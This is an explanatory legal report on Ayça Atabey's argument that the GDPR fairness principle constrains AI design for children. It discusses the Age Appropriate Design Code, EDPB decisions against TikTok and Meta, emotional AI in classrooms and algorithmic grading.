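# Ayça Atabey on the GDPR fairness principle as a constraint on AI

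## What is the GDPR fairness principle, and what has Atabey written about it?

The fairness principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to use people's personal data fairly. The GDPR took effect across the EU in 2018, and the UK kept it in its own law after Brexit as the UK GDPR. Ayça Atabey, a lawyer and researcher who wrote her doctorate at the University of Edinburgh, has published on the principle since 2022. She argues that fairness is a separate duty, which organisations do not automatically meet by obeying the other rules. She also argues that it is relevant to how companies design AI systems, particularly those children use to learn.

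The fairness principle rests on the word "fairly" in Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR. The UK version, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires organisations to ensure that personal data are "processed lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner" with regard to the person they concern. The original EU article, headed *Principles relating to processing of personal data*, has the same wording. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the neighbouring UK rule on using data for new purposes but left this sentence as it was. An argument about "fairly" in one text can therefore apply to the other, though British and EU courts may come to interpret the word differently.

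Suppose a secondary school sets maths homework on an app that records each pupil's name, answers and time spent on each question. "Processing" is anything the school or the app company does with those records, from collecting them to deleting them. The pupil is the data subject, the person the data are about. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Here the school is a controller, and often the company is too, if it uses the records for its own purposes, such as improving or advertising its product. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with the principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does. In principle, then, if a pupil thinks the app treats her unfairly, the controller has to show that its use of her data is fair, without her having to work out what happens to them.

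To process data "lawfully", a controller first needs a lawful basis under Article 6. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists seven in *Using children's information*: consent, performance of a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, legitimate interests, and "recognised" legitimate interests. The last, a recent British addition, covers five listed situations in which the controller does not have to weigh its own interests against the child's, as it usually would. A state school would normally rely on its public task. The app company might ask for consent, but if it offers the app directly to children, a parent has to consent for any pupil under 13.

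"In a transparent manner" concerns what the controller tells people. The pupils, and not only the head teacher who signed the contract, must be able to find out, in words a child can follow, who holds their answers, why, and what rights they have.

"Fairly" is harder to define. In *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023), the ICO explains it as processing that stays within people's reasonable expectations and does not lead to unjustified adverse outcomes for them. The app company might, for example, work out from the timings which pupils give up easily, and use the result to sell their parents extra tuition. Even if it mentioned this in its privacy notice and had a lawful basis, the controller would still need to establish whether a twelve-year-old doing fractions would expect it and what justifies the effect on her. In *Principle (a): Lawfulness, fairness and transparency*, the ICO treats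 the three duties as overlapping but requires organisations to satisfy all of them.

The GDPR does not define fairness. Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *Substantive fairness in the GDPR*, point out that Article 4 does not define lawfulness, fairness or transparency. Article 6 gives content to lawfulness by listing its grounds, and Articles 12 to 14 give content to transparency by setting out the information that controllers must provide, but no article does the same for fairness. Häuselmann and Custers see two possible readings as a result. Fair processing could mean no more than processing that follows the rest of the GDPR, or it could be a broader standard that also applies to outcomes. The ICO's explanation leans towards the broader reading. As guidance, it helps companies predict what the ICO will object to, but it does not settle what fairness means, and the ICO is reviewing it in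 the light of the 2025 Act.

Article 25 of Regulation (EU) 2016/679 also obliges the controller to adopt technical and organisational measures that put the data protection principles into effect, both when it decides how to process the data and while it does so. Lawyers call this data protection by design. The article gives data minimisation as its example and does not mention fairness, but the duty covers all the principles, including fairness. Much of Atabey's argument depends on this point. A company that must build the principles in from the start has to consider what would be fair to users before anyone uses the product. For the homework app, that would mean deciding at the design stage whether to record timings at all.

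Article 25 now also has a clause about children, added by section 81 of the 2025 Act, headed *Data protection by design*. The law firm CMS, in *UK data protection*, dates the change to 5 February 2026. Providers of online services that children are likely to use must take into account how children can best be "protected and supported" when using them, and that children have different needs at different ages. "Supported" goes further than preventing harm, which brings the clause close to a position Atabey had already taken. The clause does not mention fairness, however, so she would have to argue for that connection.

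### The Age Appropriate Design Code

The detailed instructions for companies are in the Age Appropriate Design Code (AADC), often called the Children's Code. Parliament required the code in section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018. The ICO issued it on 12 August 2020, and it came into force on 2 September 2020, with a year's grace for companies to adjust. The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022) is a later edition of the text. The code applies to apps, games, search engines, social media, connected toys, educational websites and most other online services if people under 18 are more likely than not to use them, even if the provider did not have children in mind. It excludes online public services of a kind not typically offered commercially, so it would probably not cover a state school's own web pages, but it would generally cover a commercial homework app that pupils sign up to themselves.

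The code consists of 15 standards. The first is that the best interests of the child should be a primary consideration in design. Others require privacy settings to be high and profiling to be off by default, and let a service collect only the minimum data it needs for the features a child is actively using. Another forbids "nudge techniques" that lead children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy protections. The standards on default settings and profiling allow exceptions if the provider can demonstrate a compelling reason. So the company that profiles discouraged pupils would have to switch the function off, or explain how leaving it on is compatible with a child's best interests.

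The ICO and the courts must take the code into account where it is relevant, although it is not a new law and a company that departs from one of its standards does not automatically break the law. The ICO warns that a company that ignores the code will find it harder to show that its processing is fair. A company that breaches the GDPR itself can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

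The ICO ties the code to the fairness principle by describing its purpose as providing safeguards so that processing "can be considered 'fair' in the context of online risks to children". It then lists eleven sets of provisions that the code helps companies comply with, starting with Article 5(1)(a) and including purpose limitation, data minimisation and impact assessments. In *Fairness by design*, Atabey (2022) goes somewhat further than the ICO and places fairness at the heart of all 15 standards, though a standard such as data minimisation is plainly based on its own principle. Still, fairness is the only one of these ideas that the ICO used to describe the safeguards as a whole, so the code's connection to the principle does not depend on Atabey's interpretation.

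The best interests standard comes from outside data protection law. Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child provides that in all actions concerning children "the best interests of the child shall ...". The UK GDPR does not mention this principle. The ICO included it in the code because the law required the regulator to consider the UK's obligations under the Convention when drafting. In *What should our general approach be to handling children's personal information?*, the ICO confirms that it takes the principle into account when it judges compliance. Because the wording is "a" rather than "the" primary consideration, a company may still consider its own interests, but it has to balance them against the child's.

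### From vulnerable people to children in school

Atabey's research began with a broader subject than children. She took a law degree at Durham and a master's in IT law at Bilgi. *Ayça Atabey*, a University of Edinburgh student profile from the second year of her doctorate, listed her thesis title as "Fairness, vulnerability and AI-driven technologies" and described her research as being about vulnerability, fairness and AI from a gender perspective. At the time she was also a consultant to UN Women on data protection, human rights and migration. A profile by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that works on data and AI, also described her doctorate as a study of what fairness contributes to the design of technology for "vulnerable data subjects", a category that would include children among other groups.

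By then, her writing on fairness had begun to focus on children. She was a research assistant at the Digital Futures Commission, a project of the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation that sought to make children's best interests a primary consideration in digital design. In a post for the Commission on 7 March, *Innovating in children's best interests for a 'fair' digital world*, Atabey (2022) argued that fairness is wider than non-discrimination, so a company can infringe the principle without discriminating against anyone. In her second post, on 26 September, she linked the principle to data protection by design and urged companies to find out what children expect.

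In *The Fairness Principle* (2023), an article for the *Global Privacy Law Review*, Atabey and Scarff argued that using emotional AI in education contradicts the GDPR fairness principle. Emotional AI infers a person's feelings from data such as face, voice or behaviour. In *Fairness by design* (2024), an essay first published on the Media@LSE blog, Atabey argued that fairness includes actively promoting children's rights as well as avoiding harm to them.

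Atabey's work since then has been more empirical, and all of it joint. At CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction, Atabey, Cara Wilson, Lachlan Urquhart and Burkhard Schafer presented *Fairness by Design* (2025), a study of how children from different cultures regard AI and fair data processing in their education. Also in 2025, Atabey, Kim Ringmar Sylwander and Sonia Livingstone audited five generative AI tools used in UK education against the UN Convention (summarised in the University of Edinburgh's *Child rights and AI regulation*). They then assessed the same tools against the AADC and published initial results in MediaLaws' *(Un)fairness by design* (2026), with the analysis still in progress.

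As the titles suggest, Atabey now calls the whole programme "fairness by design". The Digital Futures Commission's glossary, which Atabey quotes in the 2024 essay, defines this as building fairness into data processing and digital technology by "addressing children's needs and expectations while promoting their best interests". The definition expressly extends beyond data protection law to children's rights in general. It is therefore broader than Article 25, and a company could comply with that article without meeting the full definition.

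Atabey's doctoral thesis moved in the same direction as her publications. She gave a work-in-progress talk, *Fairness by design: Empowering children interacting with Educational AI*, at Edinburgh's Centre for Data, Culture & Society. Design Informatics' later profile, *Ayça Atabey*, describes the completed doctorate as research on data protection fairness and ethical data practices in the design of AI for education. She had finished by March 2025, when the 5Rights Foundation (2025) listed "Dr Ayça Atabey" among the contributors to its code on children and AI. The Edinburgh Research Archive, where the university deposits its theses, has no public text of hers, so this report relies on her published work for her argument.

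Turning to children gave her a firmer legal basis. Recital 38 of the GDPR singles children out for specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks, and Parliament required a design code for children, the AADC, but none for migrants or for women at risk of discrimination. A researcher can check a product against each of the code's standards, which would be much harder with a general idea of vulnerability. However, arguments that rest on the code and on the best interests of the child do not apply to adults without further work.

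Ayça Atabey is a post-doctoral research associate on the University of Edinburgh's Grasping Data project, according to the university's page *Dr Ayça Atabey*. She also works on AI in education at the Digital Futures for Children centre, which the London School of Economics runs jointly with the 5Rights Foundation. In a 2026 author note, she announced a move to Newcastle University as a lecturer in IT and data law.

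## What does fairness require beyond a lawful basis and a clear notice?

Atabey argues that fairness is a separate duty because a company can meet the lawfulness and transparency duties in Article 5(1)(a) and still treat a child badly. In the MediaLaws article, she, Ringmar Sylwander and Livingstone describe a service that has a lawful basis and a privacy notice children can understand. That service could still be unfair if it used children's data in ways they would not reasonably expect, weakened their agency, exploited their vulnerabilities, or put commercial interests before the children's best interests.

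Suppose a school gives its 12-year-olds a company's chatbot to help with homework. The school and the company each have a lawful basis, and a one-page notice explains in plain English that the company keeps conversations to improve its product.

A pupil tells the chatbot that her essay is late because her parents are separating. She may expect some sympathy and a shorter essay plan. She probably does not expect the company to store the remark for years and train its next model on it, although the notice covers both. This test adds something to transparency only if it is based on what children actually expect, rather than what the notice tells them. Atabey wrote in 2022 that organisations need to find out what children expect, and that expectations may differ between groups of children.

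The notice also tells the pupil that she can object. But her teacher has set homework that requires the chatbot, so if she refuses to use it she has nothing to hand in. The MediaLaws article concludes that the company and the school should both have to show that the processing is necessary and proportionate, that it serves children's interests, including their educational interests, and that pupils can exercise their rights in practice.

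The company then sees from its logs which pupils work past midnight before a test, and sends them offers for a paid revision course. The offers are truthful, but they arrive when the children are least able to judge them.

The logs also show that pupils come back more often when the chatbot writes a paragraph for them than when it asks them a question. So the company adjusts the chatbot to write more paragraphs. The company has deceived nobody and the pupils are pleased, but they learn less. The fairness principle does not cover bad teaching as such, but it applies here because the company used pupils' records to make that choice.

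Some of these four kinds of unfairness have a stronger basis in data protection law than others. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, lists 14 elements of fairness in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). They include reasonable expectations, autonomy and not exploiting people's needs or vulnerabilities. The EDPB also tells controllers not to shift the risks of their business onto data subjects. But no element puts the data subject's interests before the controller's. Atabey relies on the best interests standard in the AADC for that priority.

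### Procedural and substantive fairness

Some scholars think fairness adds nothing to transparency. Häuselmann and Custers attribute this view to Sarah Eskens and to Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt. The argument is that the GDPR does not define fairness and mentions it only in connection with lawfulness or transparency. If this view is right, the chatbot's notice largely satisfies the fairness requirement.

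Häuselmann and Custers disagree. They argue that the GDPR requires both procedural fairness, which concerns how a controller collects and handles data, and substantive fairness, which concerns the effects on people. They give three reasons. First, a controller can be completely open about a discriminatory system and its results will still be unfair. Second, the legislator used separate words for lawfulness, fairness and transparency, and recital 39 requires processing to be "lawful and fair". Third, the EDPB has treated fairness as an independent principle in binding decisions on Meta and TikTok, and the EU's Court of Justice weighs the parties' interests when it looks for a fair balance.

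Their examples of personalised pricing are harder for a sceptic to dismiss than the discriminatory system, which discrimination law arguably already covers. One is the allegation that Uber charged people more when their phone batteries were low. A company could disclose such a practice, find a lawful basis for it and discriminate against no protected group, and many customers would still call it unfair.

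Häuselmann and Custers draw on consumer, competition, discrimination and data protection law to identify seven elements of substantive fairness: good faith, no detrimental effects, autonomy, no abuse of a dominant position, non-discrimination, attention to vulnerability, and accuracy. Most overlap with Atabey's four concerns, but accuracy is a useful addition. If the chatbot wrongly infers that a pupil reads poorly and gives her easier texts for a year, the result is unfair even if the company meant well.

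However, they concede that ignoring these elements does not currently violate the GDPR, except where it leads to discrimination. This is hard to reconcile with their appeal to the EDPB's decisions. It also makes their article partly a proposal for how courts and regulators should read the law. The article therefore supports Atabey's interpretation but does not show that this interpretation is already the law.

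### Negative and positive fairness

Häuselmann and Custers recommend looking for unfairness, because people agree more easily on what is unfair than on what is fair. Atabey wants fairness to require more than the absence of unfairness. The MediaLaws article describes the usual interpretation of the principle as negative, meaning that a controller complies if it avoids deception, discrimination, exploitation and harmful uses of data. Under the article's positive interpretation, the controller also needs evidence that its data practices and design choices support children's rights and best interests.

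For the chatbot, negative fairness would mean checking that no screen misleads pupils, that no group gets worse answers, and that the company does not use pupils' conversations against them. Positive fairness would also require the company to show, for instance, that keeping conversations for a year helps pupils learn. The paper does not specify how much evidence would be enough.

One argument for the positive duty draws on a distinction between two kinds of online risk in Collinson and Persson's *What does the 'best interests of the child' mean* (2022). Cyberbullying is well known to be harmful, but a particular child may never encounter it. Almost every child is tracked for advertising, but the effect on their development or later life is unknown. A company that only has to avoid harm can defend tracking by pointing out that nobody has proved any, but that defence fails if the company has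 to show a benefit. The AADC already closes part of this gap, since under it companies should not use children's data in ways that official bodies have identified as needing more research into possible harm.

*Glossary of terms relating to children's digital lives* (Atabey, Pothong and Livingstone, 2023) defines unfairness as any decision, process or practice against children's best interests or any of their rights, even if it causes no actual harm. A lost opportunity or an imbalance between what children and companies gain can be unfair. This definition is much broader than the ICO's "unjustified adverse outcomes" and would make almost any infringement of a child's rights a matter of fairness. It is too broad as an account of the law, but the glossary also has a narrower entry for fairness in data protection law, which refers to reasonable expectations and the effects of processing on children's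 interests.

Atabey's emphasis has changed. In September 2022, she presented fairness as an "enabler" of transparency and individual rights, because children who know what happens to their data can exercise control over it. By 2024, she was describing fairness as actively promoting children's rights, and the 2026 article begins with what a good notice leaves out. She had already asked organisations in the 2022 post to consider children's interests more generally, so this is not a reversal. But the later argument suits schools better, because information gives people control only if they can act on it, and a pupil cannot do much with a clear notice about a tool her teacher has told her to use.

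### From principle to design

The glossary by Atabey and colleagues defines fairness by design as requiring that designers meet children's needs and expectations, balance their rights and interests, ensure their control and agency over their data, and treat them fairly. The last requirement is circular, so only the others help define what fairness requires.

Atabey turns this into a legal duty through data protection by design under Article 25. Because fairness depends partly on what children expect and how the processing affects them, a controller has to learn about both before it settles the design. For Atabey, that means listening to children. The chatbot company would ask pupils what they think happens to their conversations before deciding whether to keep those conversations.

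This has two limits. First, Article 25 binds the controller, so if the company only runs the chatbot on the school's instructions, the duty falls on the school, which may have little influence over the design. Second, Collinson and Persson point out that the ICO's AADC allows a company to skip consulting children if it considers this impossible, unnecessary or wholly disproportionate, as long as it records and can justify the decision. They object that Article 12 of the UN Convention, on children's right to express their views, contains no such exception, and that a small company could at least read existing research on what children think.

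A controller would naturally record all this in a data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 requires before processing that is likely to be high-risk. Kasirzadeh and Clifford (2021), in *Fairness and Data Protection Impact Assessments*, reviewed regulators' guidance on these assessments and found that it rarely mentioned the fairness principle. The ICO's template, for example, did not mention it. They argue that fairness should affect whether a controller classes processing as high-risk, how it assesses automated decisions, and whether it considers the processing necessary and proportionate. They also warn that the procedure may be the only part of fairness a business can fully control, particularly if its business model is questionable. The chatbot company could complete the entire assessment and still make its money by keeping pupils dependent on its chatbot.

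### Why statistical fairness is not enough

Computer scientists also use the word "fairness", usually for a statistical property of a model's outputs. Suppose the chatbot flags pupils who need extra help with reading. Of 100 pupils who speak English at home, 20 need help, and of 100 who speak another language, 40 do. A perfectly accurate system flags exactly those 60 pupils. It satisfies "equality of opportunity", which requires that pupils who need help have the same chance of being flagged in both groups. But it fails "statistical parity", which requires the system to flag the same share of each group. The company could pass both tests by flagging 40 pupils in each group, but then 20 English speakers would get help they do not need.

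Kasirzadeh and Clifford count more than twenty definitions of fairness. Mathematicians have proved that some of them cannot be satisfied at the same time except in trivial cases. If meeting any one definition were enough to satisfy Article 5, a controller could choose one that its system already met.

The metrics are also limited because they mostly measure bias between groups or individuals, and discrimination is only one kind of unfairness. The company could sell every pupil's conversations to advertisers on identical terms and still score perfectly on most of the metrics. A good score can therefore be evidence on one aspect of fairness, but it does not amount to compliance. Kasirzadeh and Clifford still see a use for the metrics in impact assessments, and in its list the EDPB asks controllers to check their algorithms regularly for bias.

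### Objections

Paul Maynard and Madelaine Harrington, lawyers at the firm Covington, argue in Privacy Laws & Business' *It's just not fair* (2024) that regulators describe fairness in two inconsistent ways. In its guidelines on manipulative design, the EDPB gives fairness an "umbrella function", which suggests a general ban on bad outcomes. In its Article 25 guidelines, it lists specific steps. Several of these repeat other duties. The requirement to be "truthful", for example, largely restates the transparency rules. Others are very open-ended, such as "the highest degree of autonomy possible", which a company could read as a duty to rely on consent wherever it can. That would be perverse in a school, where a pupil can hardly refuse. Maynard and Harrington also note that regulators have mostly found unfairness where a controller had broken other rules too, and that the Court of Justice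 has not definitively interpreted the principle.

The best reply is that the law often works with standards of this kind. Häuselmann and Custers defend principles as open norms that judges can adapt to new technology, and they point out that EU consumer law already tests contract terms for good faith and significant imbalance. For children's services, the AADC also sets out 15 standards that a company can read in advance. This answers the objection fairly well for negative fairness, because a regulator can recognise a misleading screen. It works less well for positive fairness, because a company that must prove a benefit needs to know how large the benefit has to be, and nobody has yet specified this.

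The idea of best interests is disputed. Collinson and Persson reviewed the academic literature on children's digital rights and found that few authors had tried to define it. They compare relying on it to "nailing jelly to a wall". Children's right to protection can conflict with their right to take part in social life. A design may also help most children but harm a few. For example, keeping conversations might improve the chatbot's hints for the whole class but expose the pupil who wrote about her parents. A company could also present its own interest as the child's, for example by arguing that children are better off with a free service funded by their data than with none.

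Collinson and Persson partly answer this by defining a child's best interests as the result of balancing all the child's rights under the UN Convention, a balance they want decision-makers to revise as the child's views and abilities develop. This at least tells a company what to consider, though they admit that the literature contains no practical method for balancing those rights. They also doubt that the ICO can just check whether a company considered children's interests, since that would reward companies that are good at appearing to do so. The regulator would have to judge outcomes. For Atabey, this means that "best interests" can rule out the chatbot company's midnight offers but will often leave several acceptable answers to questions such as how long to keep conversations.

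The MediaLaws paper derives the positive duty by reading fairness together with the AADC and the UN Convention. If the duty rests entirely on those two texts, it may not extend beyond the UK, where the AADC applies, or to anyone over 18.

Atabey could reply that the code only spells out what "fairly" already means. Collinson and Persson partly support her, since they say that the code creates neither new law nor new standards. But the same point could count against her, because the code cannot turn a demand that goes beyond the GDPR into law. She has a better argument for children in the EU, where Article 24 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the child's best interests a primary consideration for public authorities and private institutions. A court there could reach a similar reading without the British code. In the UK, the new wording of Article 25 on how children can best be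 "protected and supported" also helps her somewhat.

For adults the objection largely succeeds, although they are entitled to more than the absence of harm. Kasirzadeh and Clifford classify seven of the EDPB's 14 elements as concerning unfair practices, three as counter-measures, and four as expressing underlying rights and values such as autonomy. The EDPB also wants power balance to be a "key objective" of the relationship between controller and data subject. All of this applies at any age. If a university gave the same chatbot to its students, the company would still have to respect their expectations and autonomy and avoid exploiting their anxiety before exams, but it would not have to show that keeping their conversations was in their best interests.

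## How does fairness apply to power imbalance, manipulation and AI decisions?

### Pupils who cannot refuse

Data protection law often relies on people to protect themselves by saying no, which pupils can rarely do. According to the MediaLaws article, schools, teachers or platforms usually decide to adopt an AI tool, not children or their parents. Sometimes even the school has little say, because the AI is added to software it already uses, such as Microsoft 365. A pupil who needs the tool for homework, for an assessment or, because of a disability, to take part in the lesson at all cannot realistically refuse it.

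The GDPR already partly addresses power imbalance. Recital 43 treats consent as doubtful where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller, particularly if the controller is a public authority. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor after one of its schools used facial recognition to register the attendance of 22 pupils. The school had obtained consent, but the authority ruled it invalid because pupils depend on their school.

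A school can avoid the rule on consent by relying on its public task instead, which makes the pupil's agreement irrelevant. She can still object under Article 21, but the school can override her objection if it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds. So the rule on consent often doesn't protect her, even though it looks like the obvious safeguard.

Atabey and her co-authors put the burden on the provider and the school to show that the processing is necessary, proportionate and in the child's interests. The child's interests are the main addition, since processing for a public task must already be necessary.

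Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *EU law and emotion data*, support this argument's point about power. They count power balance among the key elements of fairness in the EDPB's guidance and decisions, and argue that fairness exists to correct such imbalances. Their example is an employer who analyses job applicants' faces on video. Pupils are arguably in a weaker position than applicants, who can at least apply elsewhere.

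It is less clear how the school and the company should divide the burden. The school has the legal duty to educate, but the company knows what happens to the data. In autumn 2022, Livingstone, Pothong and Atabey complained in *Our consultation response to DCMS's policy paper* that people disagreed about whether the AADC applied in education. They wanted a regulator with expertise in education to oversee AI in EdTech. Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone (2025), in *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech*, call for mandatory child rights and data protection impact assessments. These would at least require somebody to state the benefit in writing, but the law currently requires only data protection impact assessments, and only for high-risk processing.

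### When does a company exploit children?

Companies often supply schools with software cheaply or free and make money from it in other ways. In *When are commercial practices exploitative?*, a blog post for the Digital Futures Commission, Atabey, Livingstone and Pothong (2023) describe almost every digital interaction as an exchange in which people often give data instead of money. They ask how to distinguish benign commercial practices from exploitation.

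Atabey and colleagues published a glossary the following month that defines exploitation as taking unfair or unjust advantage of children or their data. Exploitation is commercial if the advantage includes money or another material gain. "Unfair" is as broad here as in the glossary's general entry on unfairness, so a practice counts as unfair if it could undermine children's rights.

This fits schools well. If a pupil gives up her data to use a chatbot, it was the school that agreed to the exchange and saved the money. However, the definition is too broad to answer the question in the blog post. Almost any use of data "can potentially undermine" some right of some child, so very little would count as harmless. A narrower test would be whether the company profits from data that it does not need to provide the tool and that the pupil has no practical way to withhold. That would cover advertising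 based on homework, but not an ordinary subscription paid for by the school.

### Manipulation: the TikTok decision

Companies can also give people a choice but design it so that most choose what the company wants. The leading fairness decision on this concerns TikTok and its users aged 13 to 17, and covers the period from 31 July to 31 December 2020.

The EDPB (2023) examined two pop-ups. The first appeared at registration and offered the choice "Go Private" or "Skip", according to the website Deceptive Design. Choosing "Skip", the option on the right, kept the account public, which in turn affected the child's other privacy settings. The second appeared when a child posted a video. It showed "Post Now" on the right in bold, darker text, beside a lighter "Cancel". To post privately, the child had to cancel, find the privacy settings and switch to a private account.

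Both TikTok pop-ups let users choose a private account, but the EDPB objected that TikTok had not presented the options objectively and neutrally, had made the more private choice harder, and had left the consequences unclear, especially to children. It concluded that this infringed the fairness principle, which means a company can process data unfairly without saying anything false.

The EDPB added the fairness finding late in the case, in Binding Decision 2/2023 of 2 August 2023. According to Lacourt (2023), in *TikTok ordered to eliminate unfair design practices concerning children*, the Irish regulator opened its inquiry in September 2021, and its draft decision drew objections from the Italian and German regulators. The law firm Arthur Cox lists seven provisions that the draft found TikTok had breached. They covered matters including data minimisation, security, transparency and data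 protection by design, but not fairness.

The Irish regulator then fined TikTok €345 million for the case as a whole. The EDPB had told the regulator to add a finding of unfairness and to order TikTok to remove the designs, but it mentioned no fine for unfairness when it announced the outcome. The €345 million is therefore poor evidence of how much a company would be fined for unfairness alone.

Atabey's 2024 statement that regulators used fairness "for the first time as a separate ground on its own" against TikTok is not quite right. On 5 December 2022, in Binding Decisions 3/2022 and 4/2022, the EDPB had already instructed the Irish regulator to find that Meta had breached the fairness principle on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had claimed that its contract with users entitled it to use their data for personalised advertising. The EDPB rejected that legal basis and also considered Meta's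 take-it-or-leave-it presentation of it unfair. The TikTok case also involved seven other provisions, so fairness did not stand alone there. Its new element was a fairness finding about design practices aimed at children.

The correction does little to weaken Atabey's wider argument and may even strengthen it. The Meta decisions treated fairness as a separate duty about eight months earlier, because of an imbalance of power between a company and its users, most of whom were adults.

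TikTok challenged the decision on 10 October 2023 on four grounds, according to the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-1030/23* (2023). The third is that the EDPB was wrong in law to find that the pop-ups infringed Article 5(1)(a). The others concern the EDPB's powers and procedure. The General Court appears not to have ruled yet, but TikTok is now more likely to get a hearing on the merits. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) held, in a case brought by WhatsApp, that binding EDPB decisions can be challenged and that the one at issue directly concerned WhatsApp. If the General Court reaches TikTok's third ground, it will have to decide whether slanted design is enough to make processing unfair. But if TikTok wins on procedure, the court could annul the decision without answering that question.

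Even if it survives, the decision covers only part of what people mean by manipulative AI. It concerned how privacy choices are presented, which does not include a chatbot telling a lonely teenager it will miss her. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga view manipulation more broadly, as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making. Their example is someone who sees a video game advertisement without knowing that the advertiser chose that moment because data showed they were sad. They argue that using emotion data this way may breach the fairness principle. The unfairness would then lie in how the company uses the data, even if it presents privacy choices neutrally.

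### Emotional AI in the classroom

In *The Fairness Principle*, Atabey and Scarff conclude that using emotional AI in education contradicts the fairness principle. Schools might still have better reasons than advertisers for wanting emotion data, such as noticing which pupils are lost or bored. Atabey and Scarff first assess the technology's effect on freedom of thought, non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, then turn to fairness, which they call "underutilized" and consider central to the AADC's best interests standard.

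Those four rights are relevant to, for example, a camera that scores each pupil's attention from her face. Freedom of thought protects what goes on in a person's head, and a pupil who knows that the camera is meant to detect boredom may start to censor her own thoughts. On discrimination, Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga note that companies develop these systems mostly in the West, sell them worldwide and hardly adapt them for racial, cultural, ethnic or gender differences. Privacy matters because people normally choose who sees their feelings.

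Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga identify a gap in data protection law. Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, such as health data, but emotions are not on the list. Biometric data are, but only if the controller uses them to identify someone, and the classroom camera uses faces to read moods. A wristband that inferred boredom from a pupil's heart rate would fall under the stricter rules because it would process health data, even though the camera infers the same information. The controller also does not have to tell the pupil which emotions the system detected. Because the specific rules offer limited protection here, data protection depends more on general principles such as fairness and accuracy.

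The scope of Atabey and Scarff's conclusion depends on which objection it is based on. Inaccuracy is a strong objection for now. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga cite a test of eight commercial systems for reading faces, which recognised emotions correctly between 48% and 62% of the time and did worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones. A school that acts on such readings will often treat pupils wrongly. But a better system would remove this objection. It would still be intrusive, and pupils would still be unable to refuse it, so these objections are a sounder basis for a general rule.

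Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga are more cautious than Atabey and Scarff. They think it reasonable to conclude that reading job applicants' emotions is unfair, but say only that it might be unfair in classroom teaching aids. They also point out that a human observer can cause similar problems, and that emotion data could sometimes improve fairness by exposing human bias. For example, a school might discover that a teacher regularly and wrongly sees one group of pupils as sullen. This only works if the system judges faces better than the teacher, which would be hard to establish at 48% to 62% accuracy.

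Atabey has sometimes been less categorical about emotional AI in schools. In a March 2023 talk, summarised by the University of Edinburgh, she asked decision-makers to listen to children about their expectations, vulnerabilities and needs before deciding on the technology. They would have little to decide if every use were unfair. A strong presumption against the technology, which a school could rebut in an unusual case, would fit both the talk and the law better than ruling out every use.

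Supporters of a complete ban also cite General comment No. 25, the UN children's rights committee's guidance on the digital environment. The 5Rights Foundation (2025) reads it as calling for a ban on emotional analytics that interact with children. But the passage concerns practices that promote products and services, so it does not clearly cover a camera that monitors attention in a school.

The EU has since banned much of what Atabey and Scarff object to. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 gives the imbalance of power in work and education as one reason, along with doubts about the systems' reliability. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces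 and voices. A school therefore may not use a camera to score pupils' attention. The ban does not cover a homework chatbot that infers from a pupil's typed words that she is upset, but the fairness principle does.

The UK has no equivalent ban, though in October 2022 the ICO warned organisations against relying on emotion analysis technology, which it considered immature and potentially discriminatory. A British school that wanted the attention camera would have to satisfy the ordinary rules, including fairness. Atabey and Scarff addressed their article to UK policymakers and regulators, and their argument now matters most in the UK.

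### Automated decisions

Atabey has published little specifically on automated decisions. In her first 2022 post, she quoted a UNICEF warning that governments increasingly use AI for critical decisions, such as allocating welfare benefits, and that biased data can make these decisions discriminatory. In the second, she quoted Livingstone and Pothong's view that the fairness principle is satisfied only if controllers explain decisions made with AI and the law mandates child rights impact assessments. These assessments cover all effects on children's rights, whereas data protection impact assessments concentrate on the risks of using children's data. Atabey returned to AI and the right to education in a 2024 submission to the UN Special Rapporteur, *Response to the Call for Contributions*, but in her published work she has largely left the legal comparison between fairness and the rules on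 automated decisions to others.

Article 22 of the EU GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A system that recommends a grade to a teacher who genuinely considers it falls outside Article 22. A system that picks a pupil's next reading exercise probably does too, although a year of easy exercises could hold her back more than one bad grade would.

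The fairness principle, by contrast, applies to any use of personal data, whether or not a human takes part and however small the effect. In 2020, for example, after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, based partly on each school's past results. The model lowered nearly 40% of those grades. Ofqual said this was not automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff were involved. The ICO responded that the law requires processing to be fair even when decisions are not automated.

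In the same month, the Norwegian data protection authority went further in a similar case. It notified the International Baccalaureate Organization that it intended to order the correction of grades that had been based partly on schools' past results, because it considered the processing unfair and the grades inaccurate. A pupil reasonably expects a grade to reflect her own work, and human review does not help her if the reviewer applies the same formula. This was only a notice of intent, but it shows a regulator using fairness to challenge the content of an algorithmic decision, which Article 22 hardly addresses.

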